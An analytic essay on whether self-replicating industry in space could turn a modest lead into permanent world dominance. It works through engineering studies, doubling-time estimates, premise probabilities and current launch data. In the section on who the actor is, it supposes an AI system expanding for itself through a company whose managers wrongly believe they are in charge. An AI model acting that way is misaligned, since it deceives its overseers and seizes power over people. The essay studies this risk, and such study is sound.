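# Space expansion as a route to decisive and permanent power

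## What the claim is and how to test it

Some writers on advanced AI and on the governance of space describe how one state, company or AI system could dominate the world without a war. Once AI and robots can do all the work of making more robots and factories, industry could grow in space using local materials and sunlight, without being slowed by a shortage of human workers. Whoever started first could keep reinvesting the output until they held most of the energy and matter in the solar system. Everyone else would still have Earth, and might even be richer than before, but could no longer resist.

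The strongest plain statement of the claim is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It argues that the first nation or company to take off-world resources could turn a temporary technological lead into a huge material advantage, and then dominate the others without military action or making anyone poorer in absolute terms. The paper compares this to Russia, which increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and still draws power from that land after several political upheavals. The analogy supports only part of the claim, because although Russia's gains outlasted the lead that won them, Russia took inhabited land by force and never dominated the world.

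A scenario from the debate on space governance illustrates the claim. AI that transforms robotics arrives in 2030. The United States and its partners build bases on the Moon, and their legal model, which lets private firms mine, use and sell space resources, becomes the norm. One or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining. They own most of the equipment in space and have legal or physical control of many asteroids. Later, one of them starts making solar collectors from asteroid material, and the collectors power more mining, which supplies material for more collectors. By then the company is about five years ahead, and a rival would have to launch more equipment from Earth than anyone can build in time.

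The company in this story never does anything that looks like a seizure, and most of what it does would be legal. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim sovereignty over any part of space, but it does not settle who owns what a miner extracts or limit how much sunlight one actor may collect. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* recounts that the United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have filled the gap with laws that recognise private rights in space resources, and that the biggest space powers never accepted the stricter Moon Agreement of 1979.

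### The terms

An actor has a *decisive strategic advantage* if its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The term and this 2014 definition come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The usual test case is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no one else had the atomic bomb. Whether it had such an advantage is disputed, because its early arsenal was small and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory and a great part of its army. An actor may also have such an advantage and choose not to use it.

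The *cosmic endowment* is all the energy and matter beyond Earth that a civilisation starting here could ever reach. Forethought puts it at about 10 billion galaxies with some 100 billion stars each. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, estimates that it could support at least 10^85 computing operations, enough to run 10^58 emulated human lives. The claim under test concerns only the Sun, but the other stars matter because whoever controlled the Sun's output would be best placed to launch towards them.

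A *Dyson swarm* is a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. (Forethought's paper gives the figure as "two-billionths", which is about four times too high.) A swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's output would therefore gather about two million times the sunlight that falls on Earth.

*Self-replicating industry* means machines, mines and factories that together can build more of themselves from local materials. The theory behind it goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who first lectured on it in 1948 and 1949, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). Arthur Burks, who edited von Neumann's unfinished work, describes the imagined machine in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (1969). It floats on a lake among spare parts such as switches,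 girders, sensors, mechanical hands, and tools for cutting and joining. It carries a tape that lists its own parts and how they connect. The machine reads the tape, collects those parts from the lake and assembles them into a second machine. It then copies the tape and attaches the copy to the new machine, which can now do the same.

The machine uses the tape both as instructions to carry out and as text to copy. Because it can copy the tape without interpreting it, the tape has to describe only the machine. This answers the old objection that a machine containing a full description of itself would need a description of the description, and so on without end.

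Von Neumann's lake, however, supplies finished parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, shows how little "replication" can mean when parts are supplied ready-made. A robot that only had to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot would count as reproducing itself. Anyone assessing an announcement of a self-replicating machine should first ask which parts it receives ready-made.

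*Closure* is the share of its own parts, by mass or by type, that an industry can make without supplies from Earth. The NASA team sketched a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton *seed*, the first equipment that must come from Earth. Freitas and Merkle report that earlier studies had assumed closure of 90 to 96 per cent at most, whereas the NASA design aimed at 100 per cent for materials, parts and energy. The seed included a 7-ton plant to make the factory's own computer chips.

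At 96 per cent closure by mass, each 100-ton copy of the lunar factory still needs 4 tons from Earth. A thousand copies need 4,000 tons, so whoever controls the launches can stop the growth. *Breakout* is the point at which the industry can grow without any further supplies from Earth. If chips were the last thing the factory could not make, breakout would come when its chip plant could equip a complete new factory. Because chips weigh very little and are among the hardest things to make, a factory could reach 99 per cent closure by mass and still be years from breakout.

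The NASA design did not require full closure in information. Operators on Earth could keep running the factory by remote control while it copied itself. An industry can therefore pass breakout and still depend on a radio link, so people on Earth keep one means of control after losing another.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson looked for a way to find alien civilisations and estimated how far one could grow around its star. He argued that matter and energy limit a technical species, and that in a system like ours those limits are roughly the mass of Jupiter and the Sun's entire energy output. Growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply industry a trillionfold in about 3,000 years, a short time in the life of a star. The result would be a shell of matter around the star, two to three metres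 thick, that glowed in the infrared.

Dyson said that such a shell might have been built in other systems and that he was not arguing one would be built in ours, though later writers often treat this paper as a forecast. The paper also includes no rivals, because the actor is an entire species. Building the shell would be slow, because taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Current versions replace the shell with thin collectors, which need far less material.

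The single actor in this claim is Bostrom's *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, so a singleton may be good or bad. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies existed within reach, so even one surviving rival colony would prevent a singleton. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and that surveillance and similar technologies might make one perpetually stable. He also listed dangers that a well-made singleton could avert, including a race to colonise space and a single state using a decisive technological lead to appropriate enormous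 resources.

Forethought's 2025 work shortened the timescale from millennia to decades. It assumes that AI could compress a century of technological progress into ten years and then set off an *industrial explosion*, a period of very fast growth in physical production. It lists races for off-world resources among the "grand challenges" such a period would bring.

The second Forethought paper, on whether one country could outgrow the rest, separates two claims that are easy to confuse. If each country takes space resources in proportion to its economy, expansion can make an existing lead permanent but does not make any country dominant. Expansion creates dominance only if the first mover can take far more than its proportional share. An assessor should decide at the start which claim to test. A country that already produced 90 per cent of world output before it went to space would be alarming,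 but most of its power would have come from growth on Earth.

### Six premises

The full claim, that space expansion takes an actor from a modest lead to permanent dominance, needs all of the following to be true.

1. Growth is fast. A seed that someone could actually launch doubles its capacity often enough to outgrow Earth's economy within years or decades.
2. The head start lasts. No rival begins, copies or steals the technology before the gap in time has become a gap in size.
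3. The lead becomes a dominant share. Being first by some months or years yields most of the accessible energy and matter, and not merely a somewhat larger portion.
4. The share becomes power over Earth. The owner can turn energy collected far away in space into something that people here must yield to.
5. Rivals stay out or fall behind. The first mover either stops others from reaching space or grows so quickly that it has no need to.
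6. The result lasts. It survives faults, revolts, quarrels over succession and later changes in technology.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. The first is largely about engineering. The second depends on trade, secrecy and spying, and opinion on it is divided. RAND, the American research institute, describes two positions on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In one, rivals invest and imitate until the early lead is gone, as with earlier technologies, and only the speed is uncertain. In the other, a leader might keep its lead permanently. Even a perfect model of how fast collectors multiply would not help anyone choose between these positions or assess the fourth premise, which concerns weapons, trade and the transmission of power across space.

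### Putting numbers on the premises

The simplest way to combine the six premises is to multiply their probabilities. The figures here are only illustrative. If each premise has a probability of 0.8, the whole claim has a probability of 0.26. At 0.7 each the product is 0.12, and at 0.5 it is below 0.02. The product can never exceed the lowest probability, so one weak premise is enough to make the claim unlikely. For example, five premises at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give 0.06. A strong case for fast growth, the premise on which enthusiasts spend most of their effort, is therefore not enough to establish the claim.

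Multiplying the premises' probabilities together is correct only if the premises are independent, and they are not. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI becomes extremely good at physical engineering, and that each of six premises has a probability of 0.9 if it does and 0.4 if it does not. Each premise then has an average probability of 0.55, and multiplying six of those together gives just under 3 per cent. The correct calculation multiplies the probabilities within each case and then weights the results: 0.3 × 0.9⁶ + 0.7 × 0.4⁶, or about 16 per cent, which is nearly six times higher. Estimating each premise's probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true avoids this error.

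Support for one premise can also weaken another. If industry can double in months, a given head start is worth more, which supports the third premise. But the technology for such fast growth in space would probably work on Earth too, and every power that had it would see that a year's delay was ruinous and start at once. That would make the second premise harder to satisfy.

Two errors are common in these estimates. Cautious analysts often lower the probability of every premise a little to be safe. With six premises, lowering each from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the result, from 0.53 to 0.26. A sign of this error is that the analyst cannot name the evidence for any single reduction. Readers make the opposite error when a vivid scenario leads them to judge the whole story more probable than one of its parts. Asking them to estimate the whole before the parts will expose this.

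### Who the actor is

The six probabilities also depend on who is expanding, so an assessor should estimate them separately for a state or bloc, a company, and an AI system acting for itself.

A state has an army, a treasury and control of its own launch sites, but it would have trouble meeting the second premise. Forethought points out that firms within a leading country would compete to sell its new technology abroad, so the government would need a large and well-coordinated effort to block *technological diffusion*, the spread of that technology to rivals. Other states, some of them with nuclear weapons, would also be watching.

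A company can stick to one plan more easily than a country can, and can more readily refuse sales that would help its rivals catch up. But it is subject to a government that has strong reasons to stop it and can act against its offices, accounts and launch licences without waiting for events in space. Forethought thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but does not rule it out.

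Bostrom thinks, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, that many of the factors that keep people from exploiting a decisive strategic advantage do not apply to artificial systems. One such factor is people's reluctance to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. An AI system would also need no crew, and so no life support. But it would start with no territory or rockets of its own, and until breakout it would have to work through a company or a state whose managers believed they were in charge. In the asteroid-mining scenario, the fleet and the collectors would look the same from Earth whether the company's directors or its software gave the orders.

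## Estimating how fast industry in space could grow

The first premise, fast growth, depends mostly on the doubling time. Freitas and Merkle recount a planning exercise that aimed to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-ton plant that made only solar cells would have needed 6,000 years. If the plant could first copy itself, and the number of plants doubled every year, there would be about a thousand after ten years, and they could make the solar cells in six more. The main difficulty is judging whether a plant could copy itself in a year, or at all.

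### The steps of an estimate

An estimate starts with the choice of which body to mine, because that determines the sunlight, the available elements and the travel time. The Moon is about three days away, and people on Earth can operate machines there with a delay of about 2.5 seconds. Small asteroids have almost no gravity, so landing and leaving take little fuel, but a trip to the main asteroid belt takes a year or more, and the radio delay is too long for close control from Earth. Mercury gets nearly seven times as much sunlight per square metre as Earth, but lifting a kilogram off it takes three times as much energy as on the Moon.

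The assessor next chooses the seed mass and the closure, and uses them to work out the yield, which is the tons of new equipment that each ton of working equipment makes in a year. Because the lowest yield limits how fast the industry can grow, it is best to calculate the yield separately for everything that could run short: energy, the removal of waste heat, the scarcest element, chips, and robots for assembly.

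Wear and delay then reduce it. Machines break down, and a new machine does nothing until someone has finished, moved and connected it. If k is the yield, w the share of equipment that wears out each year, d the delay in years and g the growth rate, then

g = k × e^(−g × d) − w

and the doubling time is 0.69 ÷ g years. Because g appears on both sides, a spreadsheet has to find it by trial. With a yield of 1 and no wear, capacity doubles in about eight months if there is no delay, in 15 months if the delay is one year, and in 2.6 years if it is five. If the yield is 1 and all the equipment wears out within a year, the industry never grows.

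### What the engineering studies assumed

Freitas and Gilbreath describe NASA's 100-ton lunar seed as a "strawman", a provisional design for engineers to criticise. The study is good evidence that machine replication involves no contradiction and that a rough budget of mass and power can balance. The seed's designers picked the one-year copying time as a trial value, so the study is not evidence that the doubling time would be a year.

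Even that trial value is ambiguous, because a replication time alone doesn't specify whether factories copy themselves separately or work together on each new copy. Suppose the seed takes a year to set up and a factory working alone takes a year to copy itself. After ten years, the factories could make about 51,000 tons of equipment a year if each builds its own copy, or about a million tons a year if they all work together on the next copy, because each new factory then starts sooner.

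*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), first published in 2013, describes a smaller start. The first 7.7 tons of machines to land cannot copy themselves. They make cruder machines from poor local alloys, and over six generations the industry comes to make everything it needs, while Earth sends the electronics it still lacks. In about 20 years the slow version lands 12 tons and ends with 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots. The fast version lands 41 tons and ends with as much as 40,000 tons of equipment and 100,000 robots.

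The yield in this model depends on 3D printers. The first generation of equipment has eight, which together make 4 kilograms of parts an hour. If they run 70 per cent of the time, as sunlight near a lunar pole might allow, they print the equipment's own weight in 115 days. But the second generation weighs 2.5 times as much because its alloys are weak, so printing it takes over nine months. This assumes each printer makes half a kilogram an hour, when commercial machines of the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. At 0.1 kilograms an hour, printing the second generation would take nearly four years. Metzger and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested casting most parts in moulds.

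Energy never limited growth in the model, which includes far more solar cells than the machines need. But cutting working time from 70 to 40 per cent reduced final growth by more than a factor of ten. The paper describes its assessment as "very rough", and it leaves out the cost of developing the machines and of paying people on Earth to operate them.

For the years after full closure, they assumed that energy use triples annually, so the industry would use more energy than the United States in 11 years. Metzger's own *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) allows several decades just to establish the industry.

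*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a 70-kilogram probe that could partly copy itself using current or nearly current technology. It would mine asteroids and print the structural and mechanical parts of each copy, about 47 kilograms in all. The other 23 kilograms, including the computers, sensors, solar cells, wiring and optics, would come from Earth, so a probe that sets out with parts for ten copies can make only ten. Borgue and Hein expect the design to be worthwhile on missions that need more than about a dozen probes. It would save launch mass, but it could not start the kind of growth that the claim requires.

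In *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020), the engineer Alex Ellery reports progress in 3D printing electric motors from basic materials. He treats the motor as the key to a lunar replicator because nearly every machine in a factory needs something to move it. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), he calls self-replication a near-term capability. A printed motor would fill one large gap, but a complete factory also needs refining, electronics, assembly and repair, all from the same local materials.

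### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

Part of the difficulty is getting enough of the rarer elements from lunar soil. Engineers calculated that the NASA factory, whose design uses only 18 elements, would need 45 tons of soil for each ton of new machinery. A factory that used the 84 elements American industry uses would need nearly 3,000 tons. In both cases, 14 tons or less would supply over 90 per cent of the material, so most of the digging would be for the rarest elements.

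Chips are harder still to make, because they require very pure materials, clean rooms and lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. Each of these needs its own suppliers. In Metzger and colleagues' model, the third generation has to build 80 tons of construction equipment, ten times the mass of the first landing, so that the fourth can have dust-free laboratories. The target is for local industry to make 90 per cent of its electronics in the third generation, then 95, 99 and finally 100 per cent.

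The last step matters because imports grow as fast as the industry does. Electronics make up about 5 per cent of the mass of the first set of machines. If a lunar industry makes 99 per cent of its electronics and imports only the remaining 1 per cent, imports are one part in 2,000 of the mass of all new equipment. An industry that starts at 40,000 tons and triples every year adds 80,000 tons in the first year and needs 40 tons from Earth. In the eleventh year it needs 2.4 million tons from Earth.

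If Earth can deliver only a fixed amount each year, growth stops being exponential. An industry with 99 per cent closure that receives 10,000 tons a year can add at most a million tons a year, however fast its own factories run. A forecast leaves out this limit if it assumes closure below 100 per cent, shows growth that keeps accelerating and has no line for imports.

A stockpile of chips helps only for a while, because each further doubling uses as many chips as all the earlier ones together. Simpler technology is a more lasting solution. Ellery's 2020 design stores data in magnetic core memory, the tiny magnetic rings used in computers before memory chips. In a 2025 paper he suggests a nuclear reactor like Britain's old Magnox type, which burned natural uranium and so needed no enrichment plant. Metzger and colleagues would accept chips with fewer transistors than those made on Earth. Such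 choices raise closure but usually make machines heavier or slower, which lengthens the doubling time. They also fit badly with the claim being tested, since an industry run by advanced AI would need large amounts of good computing hardware. An assessor should therefore reject any estimate that combines the closure of a simple design with the doubling time of a sophisticated one.

### Taking Mercury apart

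*Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, contains the best-known calculation of growth on the largest scale. In their plan, machines mine Mercury, make solar collectors from the material and launch them into orbit around the Sun. The collectors send power back to the mines, which use it to launch more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years to turn mined material into a working collector in its proper orbit. The machines would finish dismantling Mercury after about 31 years, moving about 99 per cent of the mass in the last four.

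The plan would not work without feedback. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The sunlight that falls on the planet, about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, would take over 300,000 years to supply that energy, even if the machines wasted none of it. The Sun's entire output would supply it in 80 minutes. Finishing in four years would take about 84,000 times the sunlight that reaches Mercury, but less than 1/25,000 of the Sun's output. The Sun gives off more than enough energy, so the timetable depends on how quickly the collectors multiply.

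The five-year build time is a delay, not the doubling time, because the mines keep launching material throughout. Suppose a collector weighs 4 kilograms per square metre and turns a third of the sunlight into power. A tenth of that power goes into launching, and half of the launched material ends up in new collectors. Each square metre then supplies enough energy to launch its own replacement in under three days, a yield of about 130 replacements a year. With a five-year delay, the formula gives a doubling time of about eight and a half months. Armstrong and Sandberg's result implies a similar doubling time of about seven months, because if 99 per cent of the mass moves in four years, the total grows a hundredfold in that time.

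A second example shows how much each mistake changes the estimate. An industry that grows from 10^9 kilograms to 10^23, the scale of a small planet, has to double about 47 times. At eight and a half months per doubling, this takes 33 years. Using the five-year build time instead would give 230 years. Using the three-day energy payback time would give about four months, which is too short because the payback time covers only launch energy and leaves out the time needed for mining, manufacture and assembly. Some advocates of faster timetables assume one month per doubling, which gives about four years. Whenever a forecast gives a doubling time of days, the assessor should ask whether it measures energy or finished factories.

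Because of the delay, reducing the energy needed for launches helps surprisingly little. If launching took a tenth of the energy, the doubling time would fall from eight and a half months to six. Halving the build time to two and a half years instead would bring it below five months. The five-year build time is therefore the most important number in the model, but it isn't based on a factory design. It stands in for refining, chips, repair and everything else that the lunar studies found difficult.

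Heat could also delay the work. If industry dismantled Mercury in four years and only 1 per cent of the launch energy stayed behind as heat, a surface that cooled only by radiating would reach about 2,400 kelvin, well above the melting point of iron. This does not rule out the plan, because material launched while hot would carry away much of the heat and radiators could extend beyond the planet. But a fast timetable has to include the time needed to build and replace the cooling equipment. Mining many small, cold asteroids would ease the problem but require longer journeys.

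### The case for short doubling times

The best recent argument for fast growth concerns industry on Earth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaces human workers with robots and AI and calculates how fast such an economy could reproduce everything it uses. With 2017 production methods, output would double about every year, or in well under two years once he includes the time needed to build factories. Generating electricity from solar, batteries and nuclear plants instead of fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

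The result looks less strange given what limits growth today. Extra factories are of little use without workers to run them, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also produce the workers, nearly all output could go into growth. Such an economy would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output.

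Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought reach a similar conclusion in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect growth to speed up in stages, as AI first directs human workers, then runs factories where robots build robots, and perhaps later controls manufacturing at the scale of molecules. A doubling time of weeks or days would need something like molecular manufacturing, and no one has a working design for that.

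Economists have several reasons for doubt, and Binder answers them. In standard theory, a leading economy can keep growing only through new ideas, which may be getting harder to find. Binder replies that this applies when the workforce is fixed, and that an economy able to build its own workers can expand with the technology it has. Another objection is that some tasks will resist automation. He answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, which would be enough for production to grow 20-fold. Others expect slow adoption, which he says would delay the explosion by a few years but not prevent it. He complains that most economists avoid the question by assuming that AI will stay much as it is, and cites a well-known estimate that it would add only about 1 per cent to American output over a decade.

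These replies are convincing for Earth but weaker for space. American industry already makes most of what it needs, using familiar methods and ready supplies of air, water and roads, and Binder's calculation shows how fast such a system could copy itself. A 100-ton seed would have to achieve the same closure with a tiny fraction of the machines, using processes that no one has run on the Moon. It would also have no freed workers nearby to do the twentieth task. People on Earth could do that task by remote control on the Moon, but hardly in the asteroid belt. It is therefore an error to apply the one-year figure for Earth to a lunar seed, though the figure is a reasonable guess for a large lunar industry that has already reached full closure.

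### The case against

No one has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials. Borgue and Hein found that the robotic replicators built so far assemble ready-made parts, as von Neumann's imagined machine did. Another NASA study from 1980, *Self-replicating systems*, proposed a 20-year development programme. Forecasts often leave out this development time, which comes before the first doubling.

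AI could shorten the development time. In 2020, Borgue and Hein thought the most serious constraint was that AI was too weak to manage mining and manufacturing, and AI has since improved faster than mining robots have. Forethought expects a tenfold speed-up, which would cut a 20-year programme to two years if everything sped up equally. But it also expects slower gains wherever research depends on long or costly experiments, as developing a lunar factory clearly would. Showing that a machine survives five years of abrasive dust takes five years unless accelerated tests and simulations are good enough to replace the trial.

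Growth is also slower at the start, so a forecast that applies its fastest rate from the first day will be years too early. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the next, because the economy begins with few robots and few tools for making them. Epoch AI's *how fast could robot production scale up* gives an average doubling time of about three years for robot production today. It also finds that the supply of one part, the precision gearbox that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That limit is about 30 times present output, and suppliers can expand, but it shows that a single component can limit how fast a whole industry grows.

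### From a doubling time to a date

The assessor can now estimate how many years growth would take by multiplying the doubling time by the number of doublings needed. The estimates here assume a 100-ton seed with full closure. For simplicity, they count only the mass of solar collectors, at 1 kilogram per square metre and at Earth's distance from the Sun. Ellery puts humanity's power use at about 20 trillion watts. If the collectors turn a fifth of the sunlight into power, matching that takes about 20 doublings. Catching a thousandth of the Sun's light takes about 51.

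| Doubling time | Years to match humanity's present power use | Years to catch a thousandth of the Sun's light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 4 |
| 8 months | 13 | 34 |
| 1 year | 20 | 51 |
| 2 years | 39 | 103 |
| 3 years | 59 | 154 |

Sending a seed of 100,000 tons instead of 100 would bring these dates forward by only ten doublings, or ten years if each doubling takes a year. More importantly, the larger seed could carry a fuller range of machines, including a chip plant, and so reach full closure much earlier.

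The studies support a doubling time of one to three years for an industry that has reached full closure, with eight months as an optimistic case. Doubling in a month would require manufacturing methods that no one has designed. None of these figures include the years it takes to reach full closure. That time is more uncertain, because Metzger and colleagues' 20 years is a rough estimate for machines that did not exist.

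## Measuring how close anyone is today

No one has made a machine part in space from local material, so closure, the number that matters most for breakout, is still zero. Seven other indicators should change before closure does. The table separates what companies and governments have done from what they have announced.

| Indicator | Done so far | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Mass to orbit | About 2,800 tons a year, nearly 90 per cent of it by SpaceX | Over a million tons a year by SpaceX alone |
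| Cost to orbit | Roughly $1,500 per kilogram | A 99 per cent fall |
| Starship | Two orbital test flights, one upper stage caught | 10,000 launches a year by 2030 |
| Mass landed on the Moon | About 45 tons in the six Apollo landings | NASA cargo contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Materials made off Earth | Small experiments | Satellite factories on the Moon |
| Robot autonomy | Astronauts still repair robots in orbit | Factories with mostly robotic workers |
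| Computing in orbit | Small groups of satellites, including 12 from China | A million satellites by SpaceX |

### Launch capacity

On an August call, SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, estimated that the company's Falcon rockets carry about 2,500 tons a year to orbit and the rest of the world about 300 (SpaceX, 2026), which gives SpaceX 89 per cent of the total. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the company's stock-market filing, its share has been above 80 per cent in every year since 2023, with about 7,400 tons launched. Musk's annual figure may be too high, since The Primer Desk, a site that cites SpaceX's quarterly accounts, gives 1,040 tons for the first half of 2026, of which 908 tons were SpaceX's own payloads. Mass to orbit shows how much hardware SpaceX can build and fly, but most of that hardware is communications satellites, which do not mine or refine materials.

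The launch cost per kilogram depends on who is paying. Developments Today's *SpaceX Launches 29 More Starlink Satellites* (2026) gives a price of $74 million for a Falcon 9 launch and an internal cost of roughly $15 million. SpaceX's launches for itself carried about 15 tons each in the first half of 2026, so the company paid about $1,000 per kilogram. A rival that had to buy its launches from SpaceX would have paid about $5,000 per kilogram for the same load.

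Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX projects a 99 per cent fall in the cost of reaching orbit. An assessor should ask what the starting point is, because the resulting cost depends on it. A 99 per cent cut from the Space Shuttle's cost of roughly $50,000 per kilogram leaves $500 per kilogram, while the same cut from today's cost leaves $15.

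SpaceX expects the saving to come from Starship, a much larger rocket with two reusable stages. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th test flight. *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026) reports that one engine on each stage shut down early and that the flight ended after nearly two orbits. On the 15th flight, in November, the upper stage deployed 26 satellites, according to *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (Xinhua, 2026). It returned after 22.5 hours, and the launch tower's mechanical arms caught an upper stage for the first time. The booster missed its catch and came down in the sea. *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026) notes that SpaceX has not yet shown that it can refly either stage quickly, which it must do to make launches cheap.

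For flights to the Moon, refuelling in orbit matters more than catching returning vehicles. Starship uses most of its propellant to reach orbit, so tanker flights have to refill it before it can take heavy cargo further. SpaceX had moved several tons of oxygen between tanks inside one ship but had not tried a transfer between two ships, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (August 2026). Each of the two flights since then launched only one ship. A successful transfer would be better evidence that Starship can carry heavy cargo to the Moon than many more satellite launches.

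### China on the same indicators

Counting launches makes China look closer to the United States than it is. Stocktwits, an investors' site, lists 54 American launches and 19 Chinese ones for the second quarter of 2025, or about one Chinese launch for every three American ones. But Musk's figure of 300 tons for the rest of the world includes everything China launches, so China launches at most an eighth as much mass as SpaceX.

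China's cost per kilogram will probably stay well above SpaceX's internal cost until its companies reuse boosters routinely. Two Chinese rockets designed for reuse, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A, first reached orbit in December 2025, but both lost their boosters in landing attempts. Recovering a booster would be progress, but regular reflights would matter more, because they are what lowered SpaceX's costs.

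China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites in orbit and has run Qwen3, an AI model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*. This is a trial, and it doesn't show whether China could afford thousands of satellites. SpaceX plans to launch its first orbital data centres in 2027, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026).

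China also plans to land people on the Moon by 2030 and to build a research station there with Russia by about 2035. The most informative mission for an assessor is the robotic Chang'e-8, due around 2029, which is to test ways of building with lunar soil. Making bricks from lunar soil would go beyond the small experiments done so far, but it is much easier than refining metal or making motors.

### What SpaceX's dominance is evidence of

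*Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a paper from the Bennett School at Cambridge, compares SpaceX with the European East India Companies. It uses data on the concentration of launch capacity and the chartered companies' record to argue that firms on a frontier can build up market power, exploit unclear law and gradually take on some functions of government. Competing states hesitate to regulate their own champions because they depend on them. In the historical cases, reform tended to come only after a crisis, and at high cost.

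The comparison helps judge whether a government would restrain a company in time. SpaceX is the US government's main launch provider, so grounding it would also ground much of the country's space programme. The decision to exploit that dependence would rest largely with Musk, since SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) puts his share of the votes at 84.3 per cent before the offering and about 83.6 per cent after it.

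The analogy is limited because the English East India Company came to raise its own armies and taxes in India, while SpaceX needs American licences for every launch and return. Market power is also separate from self-replication, since a company could become too important to regulate without manufacturing anything on the Moon.

### Orbital data centres

The nearest real step towards industry in space is the *orbital data centre*, a satellite or group of satellites that runs AI computation on solar power. It would collect and use large amounts of energy in orbit and send only data back to Earth. In the right orbit, a solar panel is in sunlight almost all the time and produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground.

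Forethought calculates that this advantage pays for the launch once reaching orbit costs less than about $250 per kilogram, if the alternative is off-grid power on Earth. At about $50, solar power in orbit would be cheaper than any source on Earth today. In a podcast about the work, Forethought says the case depends on launch costs of around $100 or less.

Cooling computers in orbit looks manageable on paper, though many people expect it to be the fatal problem. In a vacuum, a satellite can lose heat only by radiation. The space station's cooling system sheds about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought thinks that carbon-fibre panels with special coatings, running at a higher temperature, could shed 170 to 360, and that cooling would make up only 2 to 5 per cent of the total cost. Engineers have tested the materials, but no one has flown such radiators at close to the necessary size. Even at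 360 watts per kilogram, the radiators for one gigawatt of computing would weigh about 2,800 tons, more than Falcon rockets launch in a year. One gigawatt would be about half a per cent of the data-centre demand that the consultancy McKinsey projects for 2030.

Repair is a bigger worry because dead chips can't be replaced in orbit as they are on Earth, so the panels and radiators that served them go to waste. If 9 per cent of chips fail each year, 38 per cent will have failed after five years. Forethought therefore expects operators to need nearly 40 per cent more supporting hardware over that time. Limited bandwidth between satellites would also restrict early systems mostly to running finished AI models, since training a large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly.

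Forethought expects orbital data centres to become competitive within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule, but to hold no meaningful share of computing before 2030. Much or even most new capacity could go to space during the 2030s. These estimates leave out transformative AI, which might speed up the move, or delay it if companies rushed to burn fossil fuels on Earth first.

Critics mainly doubt the launch cost. A reader who commented on the podcast put the chance of either $100 per kilogram or daily Starship launches by 2032 at less than 5 per cent. The reader gave no calculation, but launch cost is the right number to question. When Google announced Project Suncatcher, its plan for satellites carrying its own AI chips, in November 2025, its researchers projected that prices would not reach $200 per kilogram until the mid-2030s. SpaceX also warns investors in its prospectus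 that any failure or delay with Starship could hold back its orbital computing. The warning confirms that the whole plan depends on one rocket, though it is not a sign of trouble, because companies list many risks in a prospectus.

Companies have announced plans that go far beyond this. In early 2026 SpaceX applied to US regulators for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. The startup Starcloud applied for 88,000, and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, for 51,600. An application costs little compared with a satellite, so these numbers show what the companies want to reserve, not what they can build. Even a million satellites made on Earth would leave closure at zero, though they would give their owner experience with power, cooling and mass production, and a reason to look for cheaper material on the Moon.

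### Factories on the Moon

SpaceX has said it will take that next step. Its stock-market filing describes factories on the Moon that would make AI satellites from lunar raw materials and chips shipped from Earth (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*). A "lunar mass driver", a track of electromagnets, would then launch the satellites into space without rockets. The Moon has no air to slow them down, and a track about 3 kilometres long could bring them to escape speed if it accelerated them at 100 times Earth's gravity.

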